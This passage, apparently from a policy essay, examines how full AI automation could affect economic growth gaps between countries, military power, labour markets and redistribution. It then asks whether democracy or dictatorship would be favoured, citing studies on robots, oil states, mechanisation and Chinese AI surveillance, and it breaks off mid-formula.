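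Economic growth can lag behind AI progress, however, because even with better models it takes time to build power stations and test drugs on patients. Economists who expect slower growth emphasise these "weak links". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a result by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. The paper argues that the last one will be verification, meaning people checking machines' work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) looks for the bottleneck in physical work. In its model, essential physical tasks keep people employed if computing power is limited and automating those tasks costs enough. If computing power grows without limit, people keep those jobs only if there is at least one essential task that machines can never do at any cost.

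Fisher and Severini also argue from history. Research on productivity has mostly tried to explain why growth slowed in rich countries in recent decades. One explanation is that a lack of innovation in some sectors holds back others that depend on them.

Bottlenecks eventually limit growth, but they may first allow several years of very fast growth. Suppose people spend 99 per cent of their working time on tasks that machines learn to do at once and for almost nothing, and 1 per cent on tasks that only people can do. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise a hundredfold before growth stops. At 30 per cent a year, that would take about 15 years. If people must still do 10 per cent of the original work, output can rise only tenfold, which would take under eight years. Either increase would be enough to open a large gap between countries, so some could still fall dangerously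 far behind even if growth cannot accelerate forever.

Bottlenecks are not necessarily permanent either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite them if task automation advances fast enough.

Acemoglu's estimate looks too low. In 2024 he assumed that AI would profitably take over only about one task in twenty within ten years, but AI agents have improved greatly since then. Growth of 30 per cent by 2030 looks too high, because factories, power grids and construction would have to expand at a similar pace, and robot installations are growing far more slowly. Growth between the two is more likely in the next few years, but the models give no good reason to rule out 20 or 30 per cent later, once machines can build most of what the economy needs.

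Even then, the gap depends on some countries adopting the machines later than others. If all of them did so at about the same time, they could all grow at 30 per cent and none would fall behind.

### From wealth to domination

A rich country has to turn its income into military strength before it can conquer or coerce anyone. When the Opium War began in 1839, China's economy was several times the size of Britain's by most estimates, but Britain had better ships and guns and won. A poorer country can also spend a larger share of its income on defence. If it spends 6 per cent and a rival with an economy ten times as large spends 2 per cent, the rival's military budget is only 3.3 times as large. Full automation might make it easier to turn income into military strength, since a factory that builds robots could probably build drones too, and an army of machines needs few recruits.

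The stronger side must then be able to attack successfully. In 2021 Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's. Three years after invading in 2022, Russia held only about a fifth of the country, partly because Western governments had sent Ukraine weapons and money. AI could help either the defender or the attacker. Swarms of cheap drones might make ground harder to capture, but an AI system that found software flaws faster than defenders could repair them might disable an army before it fought.

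Nuclear weapons can protect a country that has fallen very far behind. South Korea's economy is roughly sixty times the size of North Korea's, but nobody has removed the North Korean government, which could destroy much of Seoul. That government has lasted since 1948, though China and the Soviet Union supported it long before it had a bomb. Nuclear weapons would offer less protection if AI helped a rival find hidden launchers and submarines or intercept missiles reliably.

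Most countries have no nuclear weapons and rely on allies. Iceland has had no standing army since independence and has belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, since 1949. Relying on an ally works only if the ally keeps up with the leading country and still cares what happens to the country it protects. A country that refuses AI may therefore depend on an ally that has adopted it.

The leading country must also want to dominate. In the late 1940s the United States had about half of the world's industrial output and, until 1949, the only atomic bombs. It gained great influence in Western Europe and Japan but did not attack the Soviet Union. Another country might have behaved differently. AI might also make conquest more valuable. If machines made labour cheap, land, energy and minerals would become relatively more valuable, and a conqueror could extract them without local people's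 cooperation. That would weaken one of Fazal's explanations for the decline of conquest.

A large enough lead could overcome most of these obstacles. In the table's last row, the leader's economy is 37 times as large as the other country's after twenty years, so it could match that country's entire output with less than 3 per cent of its own. But a lead that large would require the other country to go two decades without copying the machines, buying them or finding a protector.

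### Dependence without conquest

Few countries can train leading AI models or make advanced chips, so most will probably buy or rent them from abroad. They can still become much richer this way. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the machines raised output eightfold, a country that paid foreign owners a quarter of its output to rent them would still keep six times its original output.

A country that relied on foreign AI would give its suppliers influence over it. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, and European governments found other supplies, but at a high price. A country that ran its hospitals, power grid and tax office on one foreign company's AI might have only days to find a replacement if it lost the service. Even without cutting off the service, the company could raise its prices or change how the system behaves.

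Fazal's count would not include this kind of subordination, because the country would still formally control its foreign policy. Finland was in a similar position during the Cold War, although its dependence was military. After losing two wars to the Soviet Union, it turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan and signed a treaty with Moscow in 1948, and its politicians and newspapers avoided criticising Soviet policy. But Finns kept their elections, courts and market economy, and with them most of their choice of government.

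Egypt did much worse. Its ruler could not pay his foreign debts in 1876 and had to let British and French officials run the country's finances. When Egyptian nationalists challenged this arrangement, Britain invaded in 1882 and informally directed the government for decades, although Egypt still officially belonged to the Ottoman Empire. Moscow mainly wanted Finland not to help its enemies, and the Finns had shown that they would fight hard against an occupation. Egypt's creditors, however, wanted its tax revenue, which they could not secure without controlling how Egypt governed itself.

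A supplier of AI might want concessions from countries that depend on it. A country can limit this risk by using several competing suppliers or by running open-weight models on its own computers, though both cost more than using the cheapest provider. Governments have to make these arrangements before a crisis, when they still look wasteful. A country is also safer if it sells something its suppliers need. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more bargaining power than their size suggests because AI companies depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. Taiwan's chip factories could also make the island more tempting to seize.

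## Do the same machines have the same effects under different institutions?

Two independent countries could adopt the same machines and still give their people very different lives. If so, the choice of government would matter even if nobody could refuse the technology. The best evidence comes from studies of industrial robots, because economists have used nearly the same method to measure their effects in the United States and Germany.

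### Robots in the United States

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared changes from 1990 to 2007 across 722 American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure to robots from its industries. For example, if carmakers were adding many robots per worker, a zone with many car workers counted as highly exposed.

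A simple comparison could mislead, because firms might buy robots when their workforce is already shrinking. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead in robotics and whose factories' purchases are not affected by, for example, a labour dispute in Michigan. The method would still fail if some other shock had hit the same industries everywhere, but the results held up after accounting for one such shock, Chinese imports. The exposed areas had also not followed a different path from the others between 1970 and 1990.

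They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other areas. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and building firms that lost customers. They estimate smaller national effects of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 per cent, or 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. These national estimates depend more heavily on their economic model. The same model implies that income from capital rose by 1.87 per cent, so whether a household gained or lost depended partly on what it owned.

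### Robots in Germany

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. Germany used far more robots per worker than the United States, yet the study found no effect on total employment. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but about two appeared in services, mostly in firms that serve other businesses.

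The estimates for each sector are imprecise, and neither is clearly different from zero by the stricter of the two margins of error that Dauth and colleagues report. The overall estimate is firmer. It implies that one more robot per thousand workers changed local employment in Germany by between −0.3 and +0.4 per cent, while the American estimate is a fall of about 1 per cent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries.

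Dauth and colleagues also used social security records to follow about 720,000 manufacturing workers for twenty years. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots spent 171 more days with their original employer than workers at the 25th percentile, and more than half of that extra time was in a different occupation. The new occupations tended to be better paid and less routine.

Average earnings hardly changed, but some workers did much worse than others. Those who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to leave usually took a pay cut and did not easily recover. By the same comparison, more exposed machine operators lost about 41 per cent of one year's pay over the twenty years. Most of the lost factory jobs would otherwise have gone to young people. More young people started in services or went to university instead, so they may not have been worse off in the long run.

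*Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the research, reported that productivity rose while labour's share of income fell. German institutions may have protected jobs, but they did not prevent this fall in labour's share.

### Institutions or car exports?

German law makes it costly to dismiss workers. Many German companies also have works councils, elected bodies of employees with a legal say in layoffs and reorganisation. These councils can negotiate exceptions to collective wage agreements to avoid mass layoffs. Three quarters of the workers in the German sample had completed vocational training, which may have made it easier to move them to new tasks. American factory owners faced weaker unions and fewer legal obstacles to dismissing workers.

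A comparison of German regions, which share the same national laws, supports this explanation. In regions with weaker unions, the estimated fall in factory employment was about three times as large as in regions with stronger unions, and exposed workers were only half as likely to stay longer at their original plant. But the estimates are again imprecise, and Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that the regions may differ in other ways.

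Other good explanations also exist that don't involve labour institutions. Nearly all the offsetting growth in services came from robots in the car industry. Germany exports many cars, so when robots made its cars cheaper to produce, foreign demand could support jobs at home. Germany also builds robots, and by Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, its robotics exports per worker were more than six times America's. Some of the new service jobs may be reclassified factory jobs, since a cleaner whom a carmaker transfers to a contractor moves from manufacturing to services in the statistics. The different study periods explain little, because the German result is similar when the data stop in 2007.

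Institutions probably explain more about who lost out than about how many jobs survived. Dismissal law gives an employer a direct reason to retrain its current staff, but it cannot raise foreign demand for cars.

Evidence from more countries fits this reading. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin studied 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019 in *Robots and Unions* (2022). Where unions were strong, robot use was associated with larger losses of industrial jobs for young and less educated people, while workers over 35 and graduates gained. As robot use grew, unemployment among the less educated stayed level in these countries and fell in weakly unionised ones, where it had started higher.

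The effects of robots also depend on labour costs. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) covers 16 countries and finds that robots slightly reduced job losses and slightly increased hiring, with larger effects where labour costs were low or average than where they were high. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute differences in these effects between rich and poor countries to their laws.

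Institutions also affect how many robots firms buy. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022), a study of 19 Western countries, found less robot adoption where employment protection was stricter. *The robots strike back?* (2026) reports that strikes were associated with more automation in European countries with liberal labour relations but slowed it in more regulated ones. A country that protects its workers may therefore lose some competitiveness, though Germany has both strong protection and many robots.

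### Does AI follow the same pattern?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in American payroll data up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

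If European institutions cushioned the effect, the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations should be smaller in Europe. Piergiovanni Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, tested this with data on large firms, drawn mainly from online résumés up to October 2025. Early-career employment fell more in exposed occupations on both sides of the Atlantic, and the gap was similar once they allowed for shocks that affected whole firms.

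This similarity is hard to interpret because Europeans use AI less. The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?* cites figures showing that 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for work in early 2026, compared with 28.1 per cent in France and 25.6 per cent in Italy. Either a given amount of AI use displaced more young Europeans, or something else, such as higher interest rates, reduced hiring in both places. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) notes that young people's prospects began to worsen before ChatGPT appeared and concludes that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible.

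Norway combines heavy AI use with strong employment protection. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI in 2025, compared with an EU average of 15 per cent. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, found that private-sector employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI between October 2022 and February 2026, and by 0.3 per cent in the least exposed. They estimated no relative decline for young workers, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

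Results differ across Scandinavia. Hernæs and Kostøl report that researchers in Sweden found a 5.5 per cent fall in employment among the youngest exposed workers and attributed part of it to monetary tightening. In Denmark, young people's employment fell much as in America, but workers who adopted chatbots fared no differently from those who did not. Norway, Sweden and Denmark have broadly similar unions and welfare states, so institutions can hardly explain the different results.

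Strict job protection may even hurt newcomers. Klein Teeselink and Carey analysed job advertisements in 39 countries, and King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that advertisements fell by 6.1 per cent in occupations with many tasks that AI can automate. The fall was larger where dismissal laws were stricter. Employers who expect AI to take over a job soon have good reason not to hire someone they cannot later dismiss.

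The European Training Foundation, an EU agency, concludes in *AI and the job market* that countries with strong labour protection, social dialogue and good skills policies are better able to steer AI towards improving jobs. That may be right, but the employment data do not yet establish it.

### Same technology, different incomes

The effect of government is much easier to see in taxes and transfers. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The OECD's income statistics for about 2019 give roughly these values:

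| Country | Before taxes and transfers | After taxes and transfers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| United States | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Germany | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sweden | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| South Korea | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Firms in all five countries can buy much the same machines. Before redistribution, income was about as unequal in France as in the United States, but the French state removed roughly twice as much of the inequality. South Korea, which has by far the most robots per factory worker of the five, had the least inequality before redistribution.

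The table somewhat overstates how much France redistributes, because a retired person living on a state pension counts as having no income before transfers, while an American's private pension counts as income. The contrast is smaller among people of working age, but it remains. The figures also understate what governments do, because schools, minimum wages and union law affect incomes before tax.

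### What would survive full automation

All this evidence comes from economies where human labour stayed valuable. Robots took over welding and assembly, and people moved to work that robots could not do. Under full automation, machines could do the new service jobs too, so neither retraining nor growth in services like Germany's would be a remedy.

Workers would probably lose their bargaining power too. A strike works because the employer loses output, but an employer that could replace the strikers with machines the same day would lose very little. Even limited automation seems to weaken unions. IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* describes research linking industrial robots to falling union membership in 15 Western European countries. A law against dismissal could still make firms pay their existing staff, but it would in effect tax firms for having hired people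 in the past, and it would not help people who never had a job.

Taxation and ownership do not depend on anyone needing workers. In the earlier invented example, automation raised a country's output eightfold. A tax that collected 15 per cent of the higher output would bring in 1.2 times the country's original output, enough to give everyone more than the old average income. However, governments would have to change what they tax, because income tax and social contributions, mostly from wages, provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries. Governments would also have to want to share the money, which may depend on whether democracy survives automation.

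### Can a country tax capital that can leave?

The owners of the machines might move them to a country with lower taxes. Suppose investors can earn 7 per cent after tax anywhere. A country that taxes profits at 30 per cent attracts only projects that earn at least 10 per cent before tax, so it loses those that would have earned between 7 and 10. Today part of that loss falls on workers, who have fewer machines to work with and so earn less. With full automation, the loss would fall mainly on owners of things that cannot move, such as land, and on anyone who relied on the tax revenue.

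Governments have competed in this way. The average corporate tax rate across the world fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to about 23 per cent in the early 2020s. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

Although corporate tax rates fell, revenue from the tax rose from a little over 2 per cent of national income in the average rich country in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 2019, because profits grew, more businesses became companies and governments closed some exemptions. Total taxation also still differs widely. In 2023 it was about 44 per cent of national income in France and 25 per cent in the United States, even though capital had been able to move freely between them for decades. This is only partly reassuring, because France raises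 much of its revenue from wages and consumption, and full automation would remove the wages.

Many machines would also have to stay near their customers. A company can move its profits, and perhaps its car factory, to a tax haven, but a robot that cleans a hospital in Lyon has to be in Lyon. France could tax the robot's use, what people spend, or land, which can't move abroad.

Governments can also agree to limit the competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven taxes a group's profits at only 5 per cent, the group's home country can collect the other 10 per cent, and if it does not, other countries where the group operates can. The haven therefore has a reason to collect the money itself. Most EU members, Britain, Japan and South Korea began applying the rules in 2024.

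The agreement has serious gaps. The United States did not adopt it, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let other countries collect the difference. A low-tax country can still charge those groups the full 15 per cent. The rules also exempt some profit in proportion to payroll and physical assets, which will favour companies that own many machines. Once a transition period ends, a company with robots worth €1 billion in a country without corporate tax could exempt €50 million of profit a year. If it earned €200 million, it would pay €22.5 million in tax, or about 11 per cent.

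A minimum tax rate of 15 per cent is also well below the rates in France and Germany, so countries can still compete on rates above it. But if automation multiplied profits, 15 per cent of them would be a very large sum.

A government can share in the income from machines located abroad by owning shares in the companies that use them. Norway invested its oil revenue abroad through a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each resident. Its fiscal rule treats 3 per cent a year as sustainable, which comes to about $10,000 per person, wherever the companies in the fund put their factories. A country without oil would have to buy its shares with taxes or borrowing, preferably before automation raised their price.

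## Would full automation favour dictatorship over democracy?

Voters in a democracy can make their government share the income from machines, so it matters greatly whether democracy would survive full automation. The strongest version of the argument from competition implies that it would not, because dictatorships would outgrow or outfight democracies once machines did the work. A population could then no longer choose even its type of regime. How plausible this is depends on why democracies have competed so well until now.

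### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a reluctant concession by a small ruling elite. In their theory, the majority can occasionally threaten a revolution, for example during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can repress the majority or promise it a larger share of income, but such promises are hard to believe because the elite can break them once the threat has passed. Giving the majority the vote is more convincing because it lets the majority set taxes itself in later years. Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the right to vote in Britain in 1832, said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

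The elite grants the vote when democracy would cost it less than repression. In an invented example, an elite with an income of 100 would pay 20 in extra taxes under democracy, but would lose 30 to strikes, policing and disrupted trade if it refused the vote. It is therefore better off by 10 if it grants the vote.

Industrialisation made democracy less of a threat to the rich, because factories are harder to redistribute than land. A new government can divide an estate among farmers, but a factory is worth little in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialisation also made it riskier to refuse workers the vote, because they lived close together in cities and a railway strike could stop a whole economy.

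Rulers needed soldiers and taxes too. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. About two in five British men could not vote when conscription began in 1916, and Parliament gave nearly all of them the vote in 1918. Governments that raised taxes to pay for wars faced similar demands from taxpayers. But a ruler's need for soldiers only gives people bargaining power and doesn't guarantee democracy. The Soviet Union fought the Second World War with one of the largest armies in history and held no free elections.

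Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars. They may fight better, or they may choose their wars more carefully, since leaders whom voters can remove have more reason to avoid a war they might lose.

### Does democracy make countries richer?

If democracy raised incomes, competition between countries would favour it. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, covering 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries tend to democratise just after their economies have shrunk, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate democracy's effect, depending on which years it counts as "before". The paper therefore predicted each country's GDP per head from whether it was a democracy and from its GDP in the previous four years, and allowed for permanent differences between countries.

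In simplified form, the long-run effect in such a model is

β / (1 − ρ)

where β is the gain in the first year of democracy and ρ is the share of any gain that carries over into the next year. With β at about 0.8 per cent and ρ at about 0.96, the gains add up to 20 per cent. The result is sensitive to ρ. A value of 0.95 would give 16 per cent, and 0.97 would give 27.

Two other methods gave similar estimates. One compared countries that had seemed about equally likely to democratise, and gave an effect of 20 to 25 per cent. The other used regional waves of democratisation, such as the one in Eastern Europe around 1990, because countries often follow their neighbours for reasons unrelated to their own economies. It gave about 25 per cent. Democracies seemed to gain through more investment, better schooling and health care, and less unrest, though the evidence for these channels is weaker.

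Later work supports a positive average effect, but estimates of its size vary. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) reproduces the main estimate of 21 per cent, with a margin of error from about 7 to 35 per cent. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrects for known biases in this kind of model and gets about 25 per cent.

The main critic, Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let democracy's effect differ from country to country and found an average of about 10 per cent. He also showed that the result from regional waves stopped being statistically significant when he systematically dropped 3 to 7 per cent of the observations, whereas his own estimate remained significant until he had dropped about a third. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) finds that democracy has reduced growth since 2000, probably through less investment and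 trade, but finds no such effect for the 1980s and 1990s. However, two decades are a short period from which to infer a permanent change, and these two include a financial crisis and a pandemic.

Even the 20 per cent estimate implies only a weak competitive advantage. It amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year for 25 years, after which the gain appears to stop growing. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that it would raise the average non-democracy in the sample from $2,074 per person to $2,489, when the average democracy had $8,149. Yet the share of countries that were democracies rose from 31.5 per cent in 1960 to 64.1 per cent in 2010. The collapse of Soviet power and pressure from richer democracies probably contributed more to that rise than differences in growth did. If so, automation could remove democracy's economic advantage without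 giving countries a strong competitive reason to abandon it.

### Was democracy a phase?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2021 that democracy will probably recede over the coming centuries. His argument has four steps:

1. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred.
2. Trends of that length often reverse. Ancient Greek democracy lasted a few centuries, and Europe's witch-hunts rose and ended within about two.
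3. Industrialisation helped democracy spread, for the reasons that Acemoglu and Robinson give.
4. Full automation would undo those changes. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, machines could put down protests, and a population living on welfare would demand far more redistribution.

He estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now.

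One reader objected that Garfinkel gave neither examples nor statistics to show how often such trends reverse. Garfinkel gives a few examples, but no statistics. "Often" could mean one trend in twenty, and some trends that had lasted two centuries continued for much longer, as Garfinkel himself says of Christianity and Islam. Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a database of historical trends, but until someone builds one, there is little evidence for the figure of four in five. The long record of dictatorship is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all of it comes from farming societies, and a fully automated country would be no more like them than like ours.

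The argument about automation doesn't depend on that count. In the invented example, suppose machines reduce the cost of repression from 30 to 5, and voters without wages would raise the elite's extra taxes from 20 to 50. The elite would then refuse to grant the vote. But the elite in this example already rules. In a democracy, it would first have to take control of the army, police and courts from an elected government, and the attempt could fail.

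### Separate ways in which automation could weaken democracy

Von Knebel's review separates several advantages that democracies or their citizens have had. Some protect citizens from their own rulers, and others help democracies compete with dictatorships.

| Past advantage | What automation could change | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers needed willing soldiers | Drones and robots replace conscripts | Rulers over citizens |
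| Employers needed educated workers | Machines do skilled work | Rulers and owners over workers |
| Growth made incomes more equal | Owners of machines receive most income | Owners over everyone else |
| Repression was expensive | AI watches people and predicts unrest | Rulers over citizens |
| Democracies handled information better | AI lets a central government process far more of it | Dictatorships over democracies |
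| Democracies developed better weapons | AI does the research in both kinds of state | Dictatorships over democracies |

Von Knebel thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear. He adds that dictators may use autonomous weapons with fewer scruples, and that an automated army might make coups less likely.

He doubts Acemoglu and Robinson's claim that fear of revolution drove democratisation. If it had, he reasons, countries with heavily armed populations should be more democratic, and they are not. Gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, though. East German crowds brought down their government in 1989 with almost no guns. He also acknowledges that all these explanations are hard to test because modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases.

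### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares full automation to the discovery of oil. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to build schools and courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. Oil income removes that reason, and in many oil states most people have stayed poor while a small group became very rich. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a similar but stronger effect on governments and companies, because oil eventually runs out and still takes some people to extract.

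Their own examples show how much oil states differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in such states to rulers' fear of revolt, and Oman's sultan did face a long rebellion in the 1970s. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and drones would remove this fear.

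Norway suggests that a country can also avoid dictatorship by establishing democracy before it finds oil. It had been an independent democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a free press, when prospectors found a large oilfield in 1969. It has remained democratic and saved much of the oil money. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Botswana suggests that a country need not be rich to stay democratic. Prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence, and the country has held competitive elections ever since. Venezuela, by contrast, had a dictator when its oil industry began. It became a democracy in 1958 but ceased to be one after 1998.

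Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little sign that it does, while others, including Michael Ross, find that oil has helped dictators survive since the 1970s.

Even the encouraging cases are only a partial test of full automation. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, and most Norwegians still have jobs and pay tax on their wages. Qatar is closer to full automation in one respect, because foreigners do most of the work. Its citizens live very comfortably but have almost no say over who governs them. People whose work is not needed can therefore still be well off, but their prosperity does not give them political power.

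AI may not produce large, lasting profits as oil can, because rival companies can train similar models and force prices down, whereas nobody can copy an oilfield. The gains would then go to AI's users, or to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, energy and land. This might spread ownership more widely than oil does, but it would not make anyone's labour valuable again.

### Tractors and landlords

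Farm machinery provides some evidence against the claim that elites turn to dictatorship when they stop needing workers. Landowners who depended on cheap labour were among democracy's most consistent opponents. They wanted a state that kept wages low and stopped workers leaving, as planters in the American South did after the Civil War. Samuels and Thomson (2020), in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?*, argue that tractors removed this motive, because a landowner who no longer needs field hands has little reason to pay for repressing them.

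They tested this by comparing the number of tractors per hectare with each country's later democracy scores, mostly between 1960 and 2000. In the simplest comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in mechanisation went with an increase of 16 points on a 100-point scale of democracy. The link was about 40 per cent weaker after they allowed for income and for democracy in neighbouring countries. It weakened again when they allowed for worldwide changes over time. After that adjustment, it was no longer clearly different from zero on two other measures of democracy. They describe their results as suggestive correlations and don't claim to show causation.

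In the American South, machines harvested 42 per cent of the cotton in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Mechanisation weakened planters' opposition to civil rights, though it did not make them supporters. That opposition was only one obstacle, and the civil rights movement and federal power also mattered.

The study shows that some dictatorships exist to control workers, and full automation would remove that reason for them. But workers often did badly when machines replaced them. When machines began harvesting rice in Malaysia in the 1970s, landowners stopped giving their labourers a midday meal and a feast after the harvest. Many displaced farm workers around the world could at least move to cities, where factories needed them and they could strike or organise, but full automation would leave no such jobs.

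### How rich democracies might adapt

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is more hopeful about rich countries. In his account, democracy lasts when the losers of elections would rather accept the result than pay for a dictatorship. Inequality makes this harder, because the rich then expect higher taxes. A high average income makes it easier, because wealthy people mind a given tax less as they get richer. Assets that can move abroad also help, because governments cannot tax them too heavily.

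He counts 69 democracies that collapsed into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007. Half of them had an average income below $2,500, and none had one above $10,000. The data end too early to settle the question. Hungary's average income was well above $10,000 when V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, reclassified the country as an autocracy in 2020. Its government still held elections but had gradually tilted them in its own favour.

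Boix expects elections to help democracies correct the harm automation causes. If it hurts enough voters, politicians who want to keep their seats will offer retraining or new benefits, or restrict the technology. This works only while politicians answer to voters. In American federal elections, the richest 0.01 per cent of households provided 10 to 15 per cent of campaign donations until the early 1990s and 40 per cent in 2012. If the owners of AI become much richer still, they may be able to block the policies that would calm the conflict.

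His prediction that AI will make capital more mobile may also be wrong. A model's parameters can cross a border in minutes, but a data centre or a robot factory cannot. Von Knebel thinks that computing power might resemble oil, and Garfinkel expects automation to make redistribution easier. If they are right, owners would have more to fear from voters. But redistribution might cost owners little compared with their gains, since the 15 per cent tax in the earlier example still left them with most of an output eight times as large. An elite that could keep most of an enormous income under democracy might not think a coup worth the risk.

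Poorer countries face worse prospects. If robots make cheap labour unimportant, companies may move factories back to rich countries, and poorer countries could lose the industries that have usually created a middle class. Boix expects their democracies to become more fragile and their dictatorships to become less likely to open up politically.

### What AI can and cannot do for a dictator

Dictators are often badly informed because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. A ruler also cannot tell sincere supporters from people waiting for a chance to desert him. AI could help a ruler with both problems, since satellites can measure crops and software can search private messages for signs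 of disloyalty.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether such tools work. They combined 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of government purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. Police and other security agencies bought more of this software in the three months after unrest. Some other local change might have caused both, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day, and found a similar pattern.

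They tested whether the weather conditions that usually encourage protest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition software. Simply comparing places with more and less of the software would have been misleading, because troubled places buy more. Owning one standard deviation more software reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Software bought by other agencies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local government.

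The companies benefited as well. Within two years of winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, many of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, contrary to the common view that dictatorship stifles new technology.

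Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They also don't compare China with democracies, so their study can't show which kind of regime gains more from AI overall. Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because the police are a natural customer and own millions of useful images. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the same benefit from surveillance data but also considers how censorship and surveillance could hold research back.

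More data will not solve all of a dictator's information problems. People who know that software monitors their messages write what is safe, and officials can falsify the records from which an AI system learns. Human advisers who want to please the ruler, or AI advisers trained to please him, may also keep bad news from him.

Succession is an even harder problem for a dictator, because automated guards might protect him from a coup but cannot make his successor share his aims. Dictators have reason not to name a strong heir, who might seize power early, but without one their deaths often start a struggle. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues arrested and shot Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. General Franco did choose an heir, Juan Carlos, who helped turn Spain into a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975.

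### Defeat abroad and decline at home

A democracy could end because foreign rivals outcompete it, or because its own leaders or richest citizens stop needing everyone else. Most of the mechanisms in the table are domestic.

Even if automation removes democracy's old advantages, dictatorships would need an advantage of their own to defeat democracies from outside. If both kinds of country have the same machines and do equally well with them, neither displaces the other. The most plausible advantage for dictatorships is that they could spend less on their people.

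In a fully automated economy, output depends mainly on the number of machines, so growth depends on how much output a country reinvests. A simple model gives the growth rate as

g = s × A − d

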